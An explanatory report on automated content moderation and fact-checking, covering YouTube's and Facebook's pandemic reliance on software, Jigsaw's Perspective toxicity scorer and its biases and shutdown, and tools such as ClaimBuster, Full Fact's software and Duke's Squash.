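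The 161,000 reinstated videos, or 1.4% of removals, can't be all the mistakes, because many people never appeal. Baraa Razzouk, a 21-year-old student journalist in Syria, had filmed protests and bombings in Idlib for years. In June 2020 he began to receive automated emails saying that his videos broke YouTube's rules. After the Thomson Reuters Foundation asked about his account, YouTube restored 17 videos and admitted it had deleted them in error (Taipei Times, 2020). Nobody had appealed through YouTube's own process, so Razzouk's case wouldn't have appeared in the appeals figures.

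The number of mistakes depends on what share of wronged creators appealed, which the published data don't show. If one in three did, YouTube wrongly removed about 480,000 videos that quarter, or 4% of the videos it removed. If only one in ten did, it wrongly removed about 1.6 million, or 14%.

Appeals are more useful for detecting a sudden change. Between the two quarters, the share of removals that creators appealed hardly changed, but the number of reinstated videos per 1,000 removals doubled. Unless creators whose videos were wrongly removed had become twice as likely to appeal, the removals had become less accurate. Creators probably had less reason to appeal, since most removals without human review no longer brought a strike. The rise in reinstatements is the best evidence in YouTube's figures that its reviewers had been preventing many mistakes.

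The share of appeals upheld can be misleading when compared over longer periods. It fell from 25% in early 2020 to 15% in the later quarter, but creators were appealing almost twice as often, and YouTube reinstated slightly more videos per 1,000 removals. The lower percentage may just mean that more people with weak cases were appealing. The timing of the figures is also slightly mismatched, because creators have 30 days to appeal and some cases run into the next quarter.

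Outsiders can avoid the problem by choosing a set of videos and checking which ones disappear. Syrian Archive, a nonprofit that preserves footage from conflict zones, did this every month with human rights videos from Syria. Its researcher Jeff Deutch said the takedown rate on YouTube had risen from 13% to 20% since the start of 2020. He called this a rough doubling, though it is an increase of about half. The method can't show that each removal was wrong, and some uploaders may have deleted their own videos. But it doesn't depend on appeals, and its results are consistent with the appeals data in an area where YouTube had accepted lower accuracy.

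### Videos that almost nobody had watched

By September, YouTube was bringing back more human reviewers. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, explained why in a Financial Times interview reposted in *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation* (Low, 2020). He said the machines could find potentially harmful videos but were often not so good at deciding which to remove. Human reviewers made "more nuanced" decisions, especially about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation.

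Mohan also defended the software's removals, saying that over half of the videos had no views when YouTube removed them and over 80% had fewer than ten. Press accounts of the published data give lower figures. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* put the share with no views at 42%, and MyJoyOnline (2020) reported that three-quarters had ten views or fewer.

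Removing a harmful video before many people have watched it is a real success, because the software acted before the video could do much damage. But a low view count doesn't show that removing an innocent video did little harm, because the count stops at removal and leaves out everyone who would have watched later. The most important viewer of footage from a war may be a prosecutor several years afterwards. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued its first arrest warrant based mainly on social media evidence, after videos appeared to show a Libyan commander shooting prisoners. If nobody has watched a video before it is removed, only the uploader is likely to notice that it has gone.

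The low view counts weren't a benefit of the new arrangement either. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* shows that between April and June 2019, before reviewers were sent home, 80.5% of the removed videos that software had flagged first had no views. The 2020 figures cover all removed videos, but software had flagged 95% of those first, so the different definition explains very little of the drop in that share.

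### Why Facebook's figures moved in opposite directions

Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) shows that action on suicide and self-injury fell steeply, while action on hate speech rose even more steeply. Tubefilter, citing the news site Protocol, was therefore only partly right to report that Facebook had taken the opposite approach to YouTube and erred towards removing less.

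| Pieces of content acted on | Jul–Sep 2019 | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 7.0 million | 5.7 million | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 2.5 million | 5.0 million | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 846,000 | 897,000 | 1.3 million | 275,000 |

Facebook's software removed posts automatically only when its confidence was very high. The results therefore depended on how often it reached that level for each kind of content, and on how much of the remaining work needed people.

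Software was already finding most of the hate speech that Facebook acted on, and engineers were extending it. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) attributes the rise in posts acted on to more automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian, followed by improvements in English, Spanish and Burmese. Facebook found 89% of these posts before users reported them in one quarter and 95% in the next, so posts it found first account for nearly all of the 12.9 million increase. On Instagram, action on hate speech rose from 808,900 pieces to 3.3 million for similar reasons. Most of the rise therefore didn't happen because the reviewers left.

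It is unknown how many of the extra removals were correct, because Facebook had nearly stopped hearing appeals. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) quotes the company's notice to users that "we likely won't review content a second time". According to figures collected by the digital rights group EFF, appeals over terrorist content on Instagram fell from about 8,100 to zero and restored posts fell from 690 to 70, while removals fell only from 440,000 to 380,000. Because there were no appeals, the drop in restored posts could be mistaken for a large improvement in accuracy.

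On Facebook itself, the company restored 533,000 pieces of supposed terrorist content without any appeal. That was 6% of what it had acted on, compared with about 3% in the first quarter. Facebook had evidently found many mistakes by means other than appeals, and Instagram may have had similar mistakes that nobody found.

Moderating suicide and self-injury content depended much more on people. A reviewer may have to decide whether someone is encouraging self-harm, describing recovery or asking for help. Rosen explained that reviewers also help improve the technology that finds identical and nearly identical copies, so losing one reviewer can mean losing many automatic removals. This was also the work Facebook was least willing to let contractors do at home.

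The Instagram figures are stronger evidence for this explanation than the Facebook figures. Action on Instagram had been rising, partly because of better matching software, and then fell by 79% in one quarter. On Facebook, the count had already dropped from 5 million to 1.7 million in the first quarter. Most of that quarter came before the reviewers left, so the next fall may partly continue an earlier trend.

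A fall in the number of harmful posts seems unlikely to have produced these figures. Zuckerberg had worried in March that isolation would lead to more depression, and promised to have more people working on suicide prevention. Rosen said in August that the company had still dealt with the most harmful content first. The published prevalence figures can't show whether users were worse off. Facebook reported only that suicide and self-injury content made up less than 0.05% of views, an upper limit it gives when its samples contain few or no violations. That share could have doubled from 0.01% to 0.02% without changing the published figure.

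## Google's Perspective and the attempt to score toxic comments

The Google unit Jigsaw launched Perspective in February 2017 to help websites find abusive comments. Outsiders could examine it much more easily than Facebook's and YouTube's moderation software, which they could judge only by its results, and mostly by results the companies chose to publish. Anyone could type a sentence into Perspective's website and see how "toxic" the software rated it, and researchers could score millions of texts for free. Its faults are therefore unusually well documented. The New York Times, one of its first users, also set a target with a deadline.

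*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's staff and women who had suffered in the Gamergate online harassment campaign. Jigsaw concluded that abuse drives people out of public discussion. Having people review every comment seemed to work best, but reviewers couldn't keep up with the volume, so Jigsaw tried to imitate their judgments with machine learning.

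### What Jigsaw said about trolls

In September 2016 Jigsaw's president, Jared Cohen, described an early version of Perspective called Conversation AI. He said it recognised abuse far more accurately than keyword filters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google subsidiary Jigsaw uses machine learning to fight online harassment* (2016). Rowe (2016), in *Google Is Fighting Internet Trolls With AI*, reported that the team claimed 92% accuracy and thought the software was already better than human moderators.

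The claim about human moderators is weaker than it sounds. Jigsaw had asked panels of ten people to judge comments and used their verdicts as training data. A program can predict a panel's verdict better than a single moderator can, but that doesn't show that it is better at recognizing abuse.

Google also admitted to a false positive rate of roughly 10%. If 50 of every 1,000 comments are abusive, and the software catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, it flags 140 comments in total. Only about a third of those are abusive, even though the software classifies 90% of all comments correctly. Cohen said "We don't claim to have all the answers" and acknowledged the tension between curbing harassment and protecting free expression.

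Some of the boldest claims came from journalists. Roberts (2017) wrote in *Can Artificial Intelligence Silence Internet Trolls?* that the tool "could solve the once-impossible task" of vetting huge numbers of comments, and that the Times might soon moderate comments on ten times as many articles. Lucas Dixon, Jigsaw's chief research scientist, more cautiously said that trolling would never be solved but could be reduced enough for civility to regain the upper hand. David Auerbach, a former Google engineer, told Roberts that software could learn style but not context. He predicted that the project would produce better tools for sites like the Times but fall short on freewheeling forums like Twitter and Reddit.

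Cohen said in June 2017 that people were leaving online conversations and sites were closing their comment sections, and that machine learning offered a chance to "tip the scales and reverse this trend". The claim about machine learning is too vague to score, because Cohen didn't say how many sites would reopen their comments or by when.

### How a comment gets its score

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. It asked people to label comments, then trained a model to predict their labels from the text. When a website sends Perspective a comment, Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the comment looks more like the comments that people labelled toxic. Separate scores cover insults, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity.

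Each website decides how to use Perspective's score. Rieder and Skop describe sites that warn commenters before they post, sort comments for human moderators, or publish low-scoring comments without review.

Perspective's score doesn't measure whether a comment is true. In one of Jigsaw's examples, which CNN reported, the comment "Crooked science" scored fairly low, while a comment that accepted climate change but called anyone who disagreed an idiot scored higher. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Jigsaw had no model that could recognise accurate information, and that she didn't believe one was possible.

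The score is also easy to mistake for the chance that a comment is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose nine in ten comments scored 0.9 in that dataset are toxic. In a section where only 5% of comments are toxic, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by 19 to 1, so only about a third of the comments scored 0.9 would be toxic.

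The model receives only a short text, so the score can't reflect who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before it. "You'll get what you deserve" may be kind to a prize candidate and threatening to an ex-wife, but it gets the same score. Members of a minority may also use a slur among themselves without meaning it as an insult. Hartmann and colleagues note that most classifiers of the period had the same limitation.

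On launch day, Roberts (2017) typed some phrases into Perspective for *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse*. "Nice work, libtard" scored 4%, while "life's a bitch" scored very high. A month earlier, Roberts had given the second phrase as an example of what such software might misjudge. Dixon answered that the goal was software good enough that people with decent comments would no longer be reluctant to join in, not 100% accuracy.

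### The New York Times aims for 80%

In June 2017 the Times had 14 moderators, who reviewed about 12,000 comments a day by hand, enough to open comments on about 10% of its articles. Working with Jigsaw, the paper had built a customised tool called Moderator, partly from 16 million past decisions on readers' comments. The Times planned to open comments on 25% of articles immediately and hoped to reach 80% by the end of the year.

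The Times presented 80% as an aim. Its community editor, Bassey Etim, told Poynter (2017) that the paper would push the share of articles open to comments "as high as we can do wisely". The other 20% would probably have stayed closed anyway, because they included breaking stories that invite speculation about a culprit and obituaries of notorious people. The target therefore covered nearly every article the Times might have wanted to open.

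Moderator, a tool used by The New York Times, estimated how likely the paper's staff were to reject each comment. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times, with a little help from automation* (2017) explains that moderators could check comments in a doubtful range, such as those with a 17–20% chance of rejection, and then approve everything from 0 to 20% with one rule. They could also set different rules for different sections. Digital Trends reported that the tool was approving around 20% of comments at launch.

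A May 2018 post on Google's blog, *New York Times* (Adams 2018), announced that the newspaper had tripled the number of articles with comments and opened all the top stories on its homepage to comments. If the Times was publishing about as many articles as before, roughly 30% of them now had comments, which was far short of its target five months after the deadline. Tripling the number in under a year was still a large gain.

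*Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) provides the best later figures. It compares 79,824 Times articles, some from twelve months in the three years before the newspaper began testing the software and the rest from the matching months four years later. The estimated share of articles with comments rose from about 12% to 27% for contentious social issues such as abortion and gun rights, and from 9% to 25% for everything else.

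These are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for things like an article's length, so the actual share may have been higher. Across both periods, 24% of the articles had comments. If the share was 10% in the earlier months and each period had the same number of articles, it was about 38% in the later months, which is still less than half of the target.

Other published figures conflict with these. McInnis, Ajmani and colleagues (2021) write in *Reporting the Community Beat* that the Times enabled comments on almost all articles in 2017, which Rajadesingan's counts rule out. A Jigsaw press release (2021) quoted a Times editor who said the number of open articles had risen "by about a third". A rise *to* about a third of articles would fit the other evidence much better.

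Rajadesingan warns that the study can't show that the software caused the increase, because the Times was also gaining subscribers quickly and there was no similar newspaper to compare it with. Still, all the moderators whom McInnis and colleagues interviewed felt strongly that the tool had let them open many more articles to comments. The team had about 10 to 15 moderators during those years, much as it did in 2017, so a large increase in staff doesn't explain the gain, and the software probably accounts for much of it.

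The Times had hoped that Moderator would eventually publish comments without human review, but McInnis and colleagues found that staff still reviewed comments mainly by hand. They also found that trolls could get past the software by changing one word and reposting.

### Who gained from the extra comment sections

The largest increases came in sections such as Crosswords & Games, Real Estate and Movies, while the U.S. and World sections had only average increases. Rajadesingan suggests that comments on social issues remain expensive to moderate because staff have to check facts and because AI handles subjects like race and gender badly. The software seems to have helped most with the less contentious topics, which limits its benefit to public debate.

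Roy Greenslade, a journalism professor, told the BBC in 2017 that the plan was sensible but "likely to restrict forthright debates" (BBC's *Google AI polices newspaper comments*). Rajadesingan found little sign of this. In a sample of 120,000 comments on social issues, the share classified as inflammatory fell only from 30.5% to 29.4%, and no quality measure changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. But the study could include only published comments, so it can't show which forthright comments the Times rejected.

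Rajadesingan also measured quality with Perspective's own classifiers, so the study may miss the same abuse as the moderators' tool. Meta's prevalence figures could have the same problem. To reduce this risk, two people labelled 200 of the comments, and the classifiers' accuracy was similar before and after the change. That makes a large undetected decline in quality less likely, though 200 comments are too few to rule out a small one.

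Jigsaw had wanted to bring back people whom abuse had silenced. The most prolific commenters went from about 9.3 articles a month to 11.5, while the other groups of commenters showed no significant change. However, moderately active commenters grew from 34% to 41% of the total as the share of occasional commenters fell. Some occasional commenters may have become more active, or many may have left. The data exclude readers who never commented, so the study doesn't show whether anyone felt safer joining in.

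Jigsaw's 2021 press release gives more direct evidence that the tool changed behaviour. In a controlled study with the newspaper company McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment after a warning about its tone. The gaming platform FACEIT reported 20% fewer toxic messages, and the Portuguese publisher Cofina needed 60% less human moderation. These results are encouraging, but Jigsaw chose which partners to feature. The changed comments also weren't necessarily kinder, since some users may only have been looking for wording that the software would accept.

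### Faults that outsiders could measure

In 2017 Perspective gave the sentence "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87%, while "I am a man" scored very low. Roberts (2017) reported in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* that, according to a person familiar with Jigsaw, words like "gay" often appeared in abusive comments, so the model had learnt to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. A tool meant to protect people from harassment could therefore hide their comments because they mentioned their identity.

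Improving Perspective took deliberate work, although Jigsaw said at the time that it would "naturally improve over time". Vasserman explained that Jigsaw added harmless sentences containing such words to the training data, then tested the model for this bias and published the results. Jigsaw also ran a public competition on the problem, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare for a commercial provider.

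Later studies found related faults. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective wrongly flagged African-American English and LGBTQ content more often than other text, while missing much of the hatred aimed at marginalised groups. Perspective also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. In another test, it gave a Hindi insult a score of 0.10 and the English equivalent 0.97. Jigsaw hadn't published enough about its labellers and their instructions for outsiders to work out why.

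The worst published result may be for political speech. Gervais and colleagues (2025), whose work Hartmann and colleagues describe, compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with people's judgements of which tweets were uncivil. They tried every possible threshold, and the best F1 was 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

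The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. A classifier with 33% precision and 33% recall has an F1 of 0.33, and so does one with 20% precision and 100% recall. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, a program that flagged every tweet would have scored as well as Perspective.

This result reflects how researchers used the tool more than how well it did its original job. Jigsaw had designed Perspective to find rude comments that drive people away. Researchers who used its score as a measure of political incivility were measuring something else, because a politician can accuse an opponent of treason in polite words.

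Perspective also did very poorly in absolute terms on hate speech on social media, which was closer to its purpose. But Tonneau and colleagues (2025) found that it still beat academic models on a dataset representative of a day on Twitter. A website could therefore have reasonably chosen Perspective from the classifiers available in those years, as long as people checked its decisions. Auerbach's forecast holds up well against this evidence and the gains at the Times.

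### A comment filter becomes a measuring instrument

By 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day. It was free, fast and easy to use, and it eventually covered 18 languages, so researchers adopted it too. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 83 of them, researchers tested Perspective or compared it with their own systems. Another 50 used it to study online discussion, 61 to evaluate LLMs and 29 to filter LLMs' training data. The remaining 18 were critiques.

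Developers began using Perspective with LLMs because they wanted to know how often their models produced offensive text, and people couldn't read all the output. Researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington created RealToxicityPrompts, a set of half-sentences meant to elicit offensive completions. A developer feeds them to the model and sends the completions to Perspective for scoring. Vasserman told Tech Brew that this had become the standard test, and that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used it.

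A toxicity filter has to change as people invent new insults, but its scores can only be compared over time if it stays the same. Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective and gave users no way to request an old version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset with a newer version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, cutting the number labelled toxic by 49%.

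The new scores may well have been more accurate, since Jigsaw had been trying to reduce false alarms. But a developer who compared a new model's score with an old model's published score could have seen an improvement that came entirely from the change in Perspective. Rescoring also reordered the 37 models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a widely used set of tests for language models.

Some developers used Perspective both to clean the training data and to test the finished model, which could hide Perspective's mistakes. If a developer removes every text that Perspective rates as toxic, including many harmless texts in African-American English, the resulting model will probably be worse at understanding and writing that dialect. Perspective will then give the model a good score, partly because the model avoids language that Perspective wrongly rates as toxic. Developers who use AI models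 to grade other AI models run a similar risk if both models make the same mistakes.

Vasserman warned developers in 2023 that it was "easy to overdo" this filtering and leave a model unable to talk about some identities. She also thought the industry had made progress, because people were no longer worrying about models that produced racial slurs unprompted.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective was never fit for the central role researchers gave it. They concede that their argument about the loop between filtering and testing rests on a review of papers, not new experiments, so the size of the loop's effect is unknown. They also say that Perspective looks bad partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

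### The shutdown

Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, nearly ten years after its launch. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that "AI capabilities have evolved", leaving less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and that Jigsaw is turning to new challenges. The explanation is plausible, since users on a support forum for Discourse, forum software used by many online communities, responded to the news by discussing a switch to general-purpose LLMs.

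Websites can replace Perspective fairly easily, though Jigsaw is offering no direct help with the move. The closure is a bigger problem for researchers, because nobody will be able to rerun an old study's measurements afterwards. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text for later researchers to compare against. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave its labellers.

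## Automated fact-checking from Squash to Full Fact

Perspective scored the tone of a comment, not its truth. Other teams have spent more than a decade trying to build software that checks facts, mainly because people check them so slowly. According to *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, a 2017 paper by Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, a typical fact-check takes about a day to research and write, while a popular phrase typically spreads from news sites to blogs in two and a half hours.

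### Promises from 2015 to 2017

Hassan and colleagues built ClaimBuster, a University of Texas at Arlington program that picks out sentences worth checking. In 2015 the team called a fully automated fact-checker the "Holy Grail". According to First Draft's *In search of fact checking's holy grail*, they thought it would take "fundamental breakthroughs in multiple fronts". Duke Reporters' Lab's *New Tech & Check projects will provide pop-up fact-checking* quotes a 2015 report's warning that the goal "may remain far beyond our reach for many, many years to come".

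By 2017 the team was making bolder claims. It wrote that ClaimBuster, once complete, was "positioned to become the first-ever end-to-end fact-checking system" and would show viewers a pop-up warning when a candidate said something false in a live debate. The paper gave no date for either prediction.

Babakar and Moy (2016), of the British charity Full Fact, wrote in *The State of Automated Factchecking* that with well-targeted investment "practical automated factchecking is months, not years, away". They aimed to have the first fully automated system in use within a year, though it would handle only certain statistical claims and claims that Full Fact had already checked. They thought a machine that could do everything human fact-checkers do was "a very long way off".

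Practical tools arrived roughly as promised. In November 2017, Poynter described a Full Fact tool that detected repeats of claims the charity had already checked and brought up the existing article. The fully automated system missed its deadline. Full Fact later hoped to roll out its checking tools by December 2017, according to Digiday's *5 new automated fact-checking projects underway*. But in early 2018 Graves, in *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking*, found that fully automatic verification still hadn't moved beyond experiments, mostly with statistics.

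Full Fact had a partial excuse, because it had made the deadline conditional on funding. Its first grant for the work, from Google, was only €50,000, and it announced a further £500,000 from two foundations after the year had passed. The charity's ambitions also changed. Its AI specialist Andy Dudfield said in Computing's *Scaling up fact checking* that the aim was "never to fully automate processes".

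The organisers of the Fake News Challenge, a 2017 programming contest, lowered their ambitions before it was properly under way. Dean Pomerleau, who started it with fellow AI entrepreneur Delip Rao, said in The Register's *Roses are red, violets are blue, fake-news-detecting AI is fake news, too* (2017) that he had expected it to be "trivial" to adapt spam-filter techniques to fake news. Fortis (2017), in *The Fake News Challenge Puts AI to the Test*, reports instead that Pomerleau bet colleagues it couldn't be done. After talking to journalists and other researchers, both organisers decided that automatic truth-labelling was "virtually impossible" with the AI of the time.

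The organisers set an easier task called stance detection. Given a headline and an article, a program had to classify the article as agreeing with the headline, disagreeing with it, discussing it without taking a side, or being about something else. A fact-checker could then quickly see which news outlets supported a claim and which denied it. They still hoped that software might later combine these stances to "tentatively label the claim as True or False", according to The Register's *Humanity needs you... to build an AI bot* (2017).

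Fifty teams entered the Fake News Challenge, and the winner, from the security company Cisco, scored 0.82 out of 1. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues, 2018) showed that this score meant little. A program could have won with 0.833 by perfectly separating related from unrelated articles, which the best programs could already do almost perfectly, and then labelling every related article "discusses".

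Only 2% of the headline–article pairs were disagreements, so missing them barely lowered a system's score. The winner's F1 score for disagreement, which combines precision and recall, was 0.035, against 0.667 for people. A fact-checker looking for false claims probably cares most about those articles. The task was also hard for people. Five raters often disagreed about which of the three related categories an article belonged in.

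### Four steps to a verdict

An automated fact-checker has to spot a checkable claim, look for an existing fact-check of it, gather evidence if there isn't one, and give a verdict.

Software was already fairly good at spotting claims worth checking in 2017. Hassan and colleagues paid people to label sentences from past US presidential debates, separating claims worth checking from opinions and from unimportant facts like "Next Tuesday is Election day". When their tool, ClaimBuster, marked a sentence as worth checking, it was right 72% of the time, and it found 67% of all such sentences. It was better at ranking, and 98% of its top 50 debate sentences were worth checking. For tweets, the figure was only 30%, partly because just 39 of the 1,000 tweets in the test contained anything worth checking.

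The second step, claim matching, is finding an existing fact-check that covers a new statement. A strict search misses paraphrases, while a loose one returns checks of different claims. In 2018 Full Fact's staff were writing a separate search query for every claim they tracked. Small differences in wording can also change the verdict. Graves notes that fact-checkers had to distinguish several versions of the Brexit campaign's claim that leaving the EU would save Britain £350 million a week, because some were more inaccurate than others.

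Gathering new evidence was much harder. Andreas Vlachos, a computer scientist who had worked on the problem since 2014, told Graves that his software handled "Lesotho has a population of 2 million" reasonably well, because the claim names a place, a property and a number to look up. It had trouble with "Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa", which requires comparing Lesotho with every other African country.

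Even a program that finds the right figure can reach the wrong verdict. Babakar's example was the British murder rate, which seems to jump in 2003 because that is when officials recorded a serial killer's murders. Someone could quote the figure accurately and still mislead people about crime.

Vlachos didn't expect to be able to automate the kind of work that PolitiFact (an American fact-checking site) or Full Fact does in "the next 5 or 10 years at least". The first five years ended in early 2023, and the ten-year period runs until 2028. *The State of Human-centered NLP Technology for Fact-checking*, a survey from January 2023, still called language technology insufficient to automate fact-checking in practice.

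### Squash and the empty database

Bill Adair founded PolitiFact in 2007, and readers soon began asking for its fact-checks to pop up on live television. Adair mocked up the idea in PowerPoint. Twelve years later, his team at Duke University's Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre, had a working version called Squash. The lab had $1.2 million in grants for automated fact-checking, some of it from Facebook.

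*The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* (Adair, 2021) explains how Squash worked. Squash sent audio from a speech to Google's transcription service and ran the text through ClaimBuster to discard sentences without a factual claim. It compared the remaining sentences with a database of published fact-checks. If it found a match, a summary appeared on the screen within seconds and stayed for 15 seconds. The database relied on ClaimReview, a tagging system that the Duke team had created with Google, Jigsaw and the web-standards project Schema.org. Fact-checkers use the tags to record a claim and who made it, so that software can find their articles.

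Squash made mistakes at several of these steps. When a former governor of Iowa told the 2020 Democratic convention that a powerful storm had swept through the state, the transcript read "Armpit sweat through the last week". In the first test, Squash matched Donald Trump's remark about men walking on the moon with a fact-check about permits for building roads, because both contained the word "years".

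The team's lead technologist, Christopher Guess, therefore built Gardener, a tool that let a human editor choose the best match or reject them all. This helped a lot, but Squash was no longer fully automatic. Guess told Poynter (2021) that 90% accuracy is excellent for machine learning but too low for political fact-checking, where one wrong match in ten "fuels the flames even further".

Correct matches could confuse viewers too. By the time a "False" rating left the screen, the candidates might have made two more claims, and in a debate it wasn't obvious whose statement the rating referred to. The checks Squash showed were of earlier, similar statements, so the team labelled each one "Related fact-check".

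Adair's biggest frustration was that Squash often showed nothing. In its last test before the project ended, a news conference by President Joe Biden, it found two matches in more than an hour. Guess was sure that the software was working and had no relevant fact-checks to show. Squash's matching was weak and may have missed a few, but the team's explanation is convincing because Squash could only reuse checks that people had already written. If a president makes 100 checkable claims and fact-checkers have previously covered four of them, even flawless transcription and matching will produce only four results.

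Babakar and Moy argued in 2016 that automation could have a real impact because politicians repeat themselves, and Squash's results partly support this. It did best at debates and party conventions, where candidates repeated lines that PolitiFact, FactCheck.org or The Washington Post had already checked. The team estimated that Squash needed dozens of fact-checks of a candidate, on a broad range of topics, to work well. They couldn't use it for state and local events at all, though Hassan and colleagues had named local politics as the place where harmful claims most often go unchecked.

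Donohue (2019) wrote for the lab, in *Using artificial intelligence to expand fact-checking*, that viewers of all live political speeches and debates could "eventually" benefit from Squash. The team wrapped up the project less than two years later. Adair called it a remarkable success that "isn't quite ready for prime time". That seems fair for a prototype, though Squash never became a service the public could rely on.

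### What the research was for

While a few small teams were building tools for fact-checkers, academics were publishing many papers on automated fact-checking. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, read the introductions of 100 of the most cited ones to see how the work was supposed to help. In 82 of them, the stated aim was to limit misinformation, but 56% were vague about how the work would achieve it. The most common kind of vague paper proposed to identify misinformation without saying what anyone would do with it, such as delete it, label it or pass it to a journalist.

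The clearer papers also had problems. Of those that proposed replacing human fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification, usually predicting a label such as "true" or "false". Only 31% included a search for evidence, although finding and explaining evidence is most of what fact-checkers do. Some papers proposed giving truth scores to professional fact-checkers, who had already told researchers they doubted such scores would be useful. Only 18% of the papers that described a clear use cited evidence that it would work.

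Schlichtkrull and colleagues looked mainly at introductions, so they may have missed explanations later in the papers, and highly cited papers tend to be older. But they work in this field, and one of their examples of vagueness is the 2018 paper that Vlachos co-wrote to introduce FEVER, probably the best-known benchmark for automated fact-checking.

In the FEVER benchmark, a program must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. Graves reported that an early system got about 25% of the claims right. A program also had to find the right sentences as evidence, so its score could be lower than the one in three expected from guessing the answer alone. The claims are simple. *Automated fact checking*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives "Adrienne Bailon is an accountant" as an example. People wrote such claims by adapting sentences from Wikipedia,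 so a high score is weak evidence of how well a program would handle a politician's misleading statistic.

*WhatTheWikiFact* (2021) reports that its developers built their system because they knew of no publicly available one based on FEVER, despite FEVER's popularity with researchers. A later benchmark, AVeriTeC, which Schlichtkrull and Vlachos helped create, uses real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. It is therefore a much better test of the third and fourth steps, but it measures only whether software agrees with a finished fact-check and doesn't show whether the software saves journalists time.

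Full Fact had proposed a more practical measure in 2016. Babakar and Moy said a successful tool saves fact-checkers time and makes their work more effective at limiting the spread of unsubstantiated claims. They preferred a tool that checked 10% of claims accurately to one that checked 20% but got half of them wrong, because someone would have to find and correct the errors.

### The tools that fact-checkers kept

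By that measure, the first two steps have succeeded. The tools that Full Fact and the Argentine organisation Chequeado presented at a 2022 conference ran around the clock. Abels (2022), in *What is the future of automated fact-checking?*, describes how one tool collected sentences from the media a fact-checker chose to monitor and displayed only those with a factual claim. Another searched for repeats of claims fact-checkers had already covered. A third looked up relevant statistics so that staff could spend less time on claims that were probably true. Chequeado was using the prototype on presidential speeches.

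The Spanish site Newtral had software that watched the Twitter accounts of 400 politicians and alerted staff to factual claims. Its chief technology officer said this cut the time spent on political monitoring by 90%. That is the developer's own estimate, and monitoring is only part of the job. But the figure is plausible, because reading hundreds of feeds is slow work that software does well. Full Fact has since licensed its tools to fact-checkers in other countries.

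Finding claims faster doesn't necessarily produce more fact-checks. *Fact-checking automation with a human touch* (Adair, Stencel et al., 2018) describes a Duke system that automatically emailed ClaimBuster's highest-scoring sentences to fact-checkers. According to Donohue, by 2019 it was finding so many claims that they "didn't even have time to read them". The lab then had a person pick out the best ones. Once software could find claims quickly, the shortage of people to do the remaining work mattered even more.

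LLMs could ease that shortage, because they have changed all four steps. Older systems needed thousands of labelled sentences to learn what a checkable claim looks like, and they missed claims that a speaker only implied. An LLM can follow a written description of what to look for and use the surrounding conversation as context. It can also tell whether two differently worded sentences make the same claim, which would have prevented Squash's match between the moon and the road permits. Given a search engine, it can gather evidence on a claim that nobody has checked and draft a verdict with its sources.

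A new version of Squash therefore wouldn't have to go most of a news conference without showing a verdict, but because it would reach its own verdicts, it could get the facts wrong. The original reused verdicts from professional fact-checkers, so its worst error was to show an irrelevant one. If the new version gave 60 verdicts in an hour and 90% were right, viewers would see six wrong ones, and a human editor would have little time to catch them.

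Full Fact has taken on the job of evaluating LLMs because many people now ask a chatbot directly instead of consulting a fact-checker. *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the charity has a £400,000 grant for the first year of a project to measure how accurate and reliable LLMs are, including how transparent their sourcing is and how up to date their answers are.

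### What a label does

A fact-check can change only the minds of people who see it. The best evidence on how seeing one affects people comes from the psychologists Cameron Martel and David Rand, who in 2024 pooled 21 experiments with more than 14,000 participants. Fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing of them by about 25%. These are relative reductions, so if 40% of people would believe a headline without a label, about 29% would believe it with one. Labels also worked on people who distrusted fact-checkers, though less well.

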